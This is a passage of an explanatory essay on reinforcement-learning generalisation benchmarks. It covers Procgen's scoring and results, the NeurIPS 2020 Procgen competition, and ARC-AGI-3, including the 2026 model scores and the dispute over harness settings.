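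Real benchmark games are not a random sample. Procgen's designers deliberately imitated the style of Atari and Gym Retro games, in which success depends mainly on spotting the important objects and reacting correctly. By default the games need little or no memory. Averaging cancels the quirks of single games but keeps whatever all of them share, so a method that helps agents to remember would gain almost nothing on the standard suite, however useful it might be elsewhere. (Some of the games have variants that do require memory, with larger worlds or a restricted view.)

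A method that gains 0.1 in eight games and loses 0.1 in the other eight has the same mean score as one that changes nothing. Researchers who report the mean should therefore also publish the scores for each game, as Cobbe and colleagues did in their plots.

### How Procgen works

Procgen's 16 games include CoinRun. In others, the player is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze, a fish that grows by eating smaller fish, or a thief who needs coloured keys to reach a gem. All 16 use 64 by 64 pixel images and the same 15 actions, so researchers can train on any of them without changing the network. The generators vary the layout, the artwork and the positions or timing of objects.

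To measure generalisation, researchers train an agent on 500 levels of one game, normally for 200 million time steps, then test it zero-shot on new levels from the same generator. They train a new agent for each of the 16 games. For each game, they normalise the average return using a low reference, R_min, and a high one, R_max. The score for the suite is the mean of the 16 normalised returns.

The constant R_min is the score of an agent trained with its view of the game blacked out, so it measures the return an agent can get without seeing the game. R_max is usually the highest possible return. For two games where this could not be worked out, Cobbe and colleagues used the score that PPO reached after 8 billion time steps.

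In CoinRun the coin is worth 10 points, and the normalisation constants are R_min = 5 and R_max = 10. An agent that gets the coin on 80% of new levels averages 8 points, so its normalised return is (8 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.6. A blind agent gets the coin about half the time, so its normalised return is about 0. In BigFish the constants are 0 and 40, so an average of 8 points would give a normalised return of only 0.2.

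Under this rule, games where agents' scores vary widely influence the mean more than games where all agents do about equally well. Cobbe and colleagues tried to limit this problem by giving the games similar difficulty. They preferred the mean to the median because the mean responds to changes in every game.

### What the 16 games showed

Training sets in the main experiment ranged from 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents strongly overfitted to the small sets in almost every game, so CoinRun was not an exception. In some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. The standard training set of 500 levels, the same size as in CoinRun, is near the point where agents start to generalise.

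In many games the score on training levels also rose once the training set was large enough, as it had in CoinRun-Platforms. In some games the gap between training and test scores was small only because agents played badly on both sets of levels.

Another experiment imitated the way Atari games order their levels. Every episode began on the same level, and the agent moved to the next in a fixed sequence each time it succeeded. The first failure ended the episode. In most games, agents became competent at the early levels and seemed to be making good progress. When Cobbe and colleagues put the levels in random order, the same agents did very badly, and the team concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

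The small number of levels, rather than their fixed order, explains much of the result. Agents rarely got past the twentieth level, so most had practised on no more than about 20, well below the 100 at which overfitting was already severe. The experiment used the easy version of the games, so the levels were not too hard to learn from.

Doubling and quadrupling the width of the IMPALA network, which multiplies the number of parameters by about 4 and 16, significantly improved both learning speed and scores on new levels. The small Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train, although it had solved about 90% of levels in CoinRun when the supply of training levels was unlimited. A researcher who knew only CoinRun would have thought the network weaker but usable.

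### What a run of the suite costs

Training PPO on one Procgen game takes about 24 GPU-hours, so one run of the whole 16-game suite takes about 384 GPU-hours, or 16 days on a single GPU. On the easy setting, which uses 25 million time steps and 200 training levels, a game takes about 3 GPU-hours and the suite about 48.

Repeat runs multiply these figures. Ten runs per game, as in the Procgen results that Agarwal and colleagues examined, take 3,840 GPU-hours on the hard setting and 480 on the easy one. The experiment with different training sets used four runs per game, so each size of training set took about 1,536 GPU-hours. Cobbe and colleagues considered it impractical to repeat that experiment regularly, so they recommended a single size.

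But the fair comparison is between two ways of spending the same budget. With 384 GPU-hours, a researcher can train one agent on each of 16 games or 16 agents on one game. Suppose that a method's lead varies between games with a standard deviation of 0.2, and between runs on the same game with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard errors of its average lead are then

- **16 games, one run each:** √(0.2²/16 + 0.05²/16) ≈ 0.05
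- **one game, 16 runs:** √(0.2² + 0.05²/16) ≈ 0.20.

The figures are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever games differ. Sixteen runs on one game give a very precise estimate for that game but a poor one for games in general. Most of the work in a collection is therefore designing and maintaining the games, rather than training on them.

### Many tasks in one world

A good Procgen score, like a good Atari score, is evidence that the algorithm is general, but not that any one agent is. A separate agent is trained on each game, so the one that learns to find cheese in Maze never plays BigFish and would probably do very badly at it.

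Animal-AI and Meta-World mix the two approaches by putting many kinds of task into one world. A single agent has to handle all of them, and it can apply what it learns in one task to another because the physics stays the same. This avoids the unfairness of testing an agent on a game that has nothing in common with its training. It also tests more than whether the agent can handle a new maze or a new arrangement of saws.

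However, results still depend on the quirks of the one world. All of Animal-AI's tests involve steering a ball that cannot grip, and every Meta-World task uses the same arm and depends on how the designers scaled the rewards. A world with many tasks can also reserve too few for testing. Meta-World holds out only five, and by the formula for G games, five tasks give a standard error almost twice as large as 16 would.

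### Hidden games in the 2020 competition

An algorithm tuned on 16 public games may work better on those games than on others. A competition at NeurIPS 2020, a large machine-learning conference, checked for this with four extra games that entrants never saw (Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone). *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes the competition. Entrants submitted training code rather than trained agents. The organisers ran that code separately on each game, for 8 million time steps and at most two hours on one graphics processor, then tested the resulting agents on 1,000 random levels.

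The ten finalists competed in two tracks. Their agents could train on only 200 levels of each game in the generalisation track, and on an unlimited number in the sample-efficiency track. The table gives mean normalised returns over all 20 games.

| Team | Base algorithm | 200 training levels | Unlimited training levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | PPG | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Alpha | – | 0.52 | 0.71 |
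| ttom | PPO | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Gamma | PPG | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| zero | Soft actor-critic | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Xiaocheng Tang | PPO | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Joao Schapke | P3O | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Paseul | – | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| three_thirds | Reactor and soft actor-critic | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Organisers' baseline | PPO | 0.20 | 0.37 |

Phasic policy gradient (PPG) extends PPO by partly separating the training of the policy from the training of the estimate of future reward. It won both tracks, but a well-tuned ordinary PPO came second in generalisation with more than twice the baseline's score.

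The two tracks ranked the teams differently. Schapke came second with unlimited levels and eighth with 200, while MSRL came seventh with unlimited levels and second with 200. Across the ten teams, the rank correlation between the tracks is only about 0.3, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Teams could enter different code in each track, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the result supports the decision in both CoinRun and Procgen to measure generalisation using a fixed set of levels.

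The hidden games provide limited evidence of generalisation. They made up a fifth of the final score, which also included the public games, so a team could have done well overall with mediocre results on all four hidden games. But they counted for half of the score in the previous round, so a method that failed on unfamiliar games would have had trouble reaching the final.

The developers had never seen Hovercraft, but their agents trained on it before being tested on it. The competition therefore tested whether an algorithm works on games it was not designed for, not whether an agent can play a game it has not practised.

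### Did CoinRun's remedies work in other games?

In CoinRun, an L2 penalty, dropout, data augmentation and batch normalisation all improved play on new levels, and random actions helped more than any of them. The finalists' accounts, which Mohanty and colleagues collected, suggest that some of these findings also held in their competition.

The L2 penalty carried over. MSRL credited it, along with careful tuning, for a large improvement over the baseline, but found no benefit from augmentation, batch normalisation or dropout. TRI and Gamma both used augmentation. TRI found that shifting the image by a random amount worked most consistently, and Gamma found that the policy became unstable unless a good share of images stayed unaltered. Wider networks also carried over, and ttom called them the biggest single improvement.

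Randomness had mixed results. Gamma's agents got stuck when they always took the action they rated highest, as Ghosh and colleagues would predict, but died too early when they chose at random according to the policy's probabilities. Choosing at random but giving extra weight to the likelier actions raised scores in every game. Adding noise to the network's weights to encourage exploration did not help.

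These reports come from contestants who changed several things at once and could train for only 8 million time steps, a thirty-second of what the main CoinRun agents had. Augmentation may need longer training to help. The finalists' experience is therefore a reason to doubt that a remedy that works in one game will work in 20, but it isn't enough to show which remedies are best.

### ARC-AGI-3: one agent, many unfamiliar games

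Unlike the benchmarks so far, ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, gives one agent a large number of different games that it has never played. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of turn-based puzzle games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. Each game has several levels that introduce its rules and then combine them. The public games have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026), which tests an agent on them.

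Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal. It has to find them out by playing, so the test allows learning, but mostly within a single game and with every move counted. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent needs a, its score for that level is

(h/a)²,

with a limit on the credit for beating the baseline. An agent that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, they count for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths, so an agent that gets stuck after the third can score at most 40%. The total is the average over games. Like regret in bsuite, this measure charges the agent for its exploration as well as for its final mistakes.

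The foundation reports that people can solve all of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level, so the result does not mean that a typical person could finish all of the games.

Its designers had learned from two earlier ARC benchmarks, whose public and private puzzles were alike. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the correct ones, perhaps millions of times. The foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not. It noticed that Gemini 3, a Google model, used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned that numbering.

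This problem affects any benchmark whose training and test levels come from one source, including Procgen. With 10,000 training levels, the gap between training and test scores closes, but perhaps partly because a new level is likely to resemble one the agent has practised. ARC-AGI-3's private games are therefore deliberately unlike the public ones. The designers also checked whether one program could solve two games while being less than half as long as two separate programs, which would probably mean the games were too similar to each other.

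### From under 1% to 100%

In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, according to ARC Prize's published results. The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

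| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score with the standard harness, 81.2%. So the ranking of the leading models can change with the harness, even on the same games.

The argument about this began in July, after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official ARC-AGI-3 test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the score to a setup that made the model lose its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize replied that a common setup without company-specific settings keeps the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

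Both sides have a point, but they are answering different questions. A common harness is a reasonable way to compare models, but taking away an AI system's memory after every move makes little sense when testing whether it can master an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize says the adapter contains no hints about the games, so the higher scores are good evidence that current systems can master unfamiliar ones. With or without the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than the March models, and ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

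Researchers at Duke University used three of the public games to build a harness around Claude Opus 4.6 that did contain human ideas about the games. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, TR87, but left it at 0% on another, BP35. Anyone who had tested it only on TR87 would have thought the problem was solved, which is a clear reason to test on many games.

The official leaderboard excludes such specialised systems, but the annual competition allows them. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using an open model on one graphics processor without internet access. The agent tested ideas about a game's rules in short bursts of moves and kept files of what it had confirmed or ruled out, which it could consult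 later. It did not train its network on the test games.

As in Animal-AI, a score alone doesn't show how much of an agent's performance comes from its ability to generalise and how much from its developers' preparation. Keeping the games private prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but a company can still train it on thousands of invented games in the same format. The foundation describes this as a form of overfitting that it wants to discount.

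Language models make it easier to find out why an agent failed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* used coding agents to compare the models' recorded reasoning, step by step, with a winning strategy that researchers had written for each public game. A PPO agent stuck at a locked door leaves no such record. The method is reliable only to the extent that the written reasoning reflects how the model chose its moves, but it weakens one of the main objections to complex environments, which is that failures in them are hard to explain.

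Testing this way is expensive. GPT-6 Astra's best run with the standard harness cost about $26,000, and its best with the adapter cost about $19,000. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, a full run of Procgen, including training, would cost under $800.

Even the 55 games in ARC-AGI-3 have a lot in common. One studio made them all, and they are all silent, turn-based puzzles on a grid. The designers wanted to test reasoning, so they deliberately left out fast reactions and difficult perception. A perfect score therefore wouldn't help much in predicting whether a system could climb Obstacle Tower, where it would have to judge distances from a moving camera and time its jumps.
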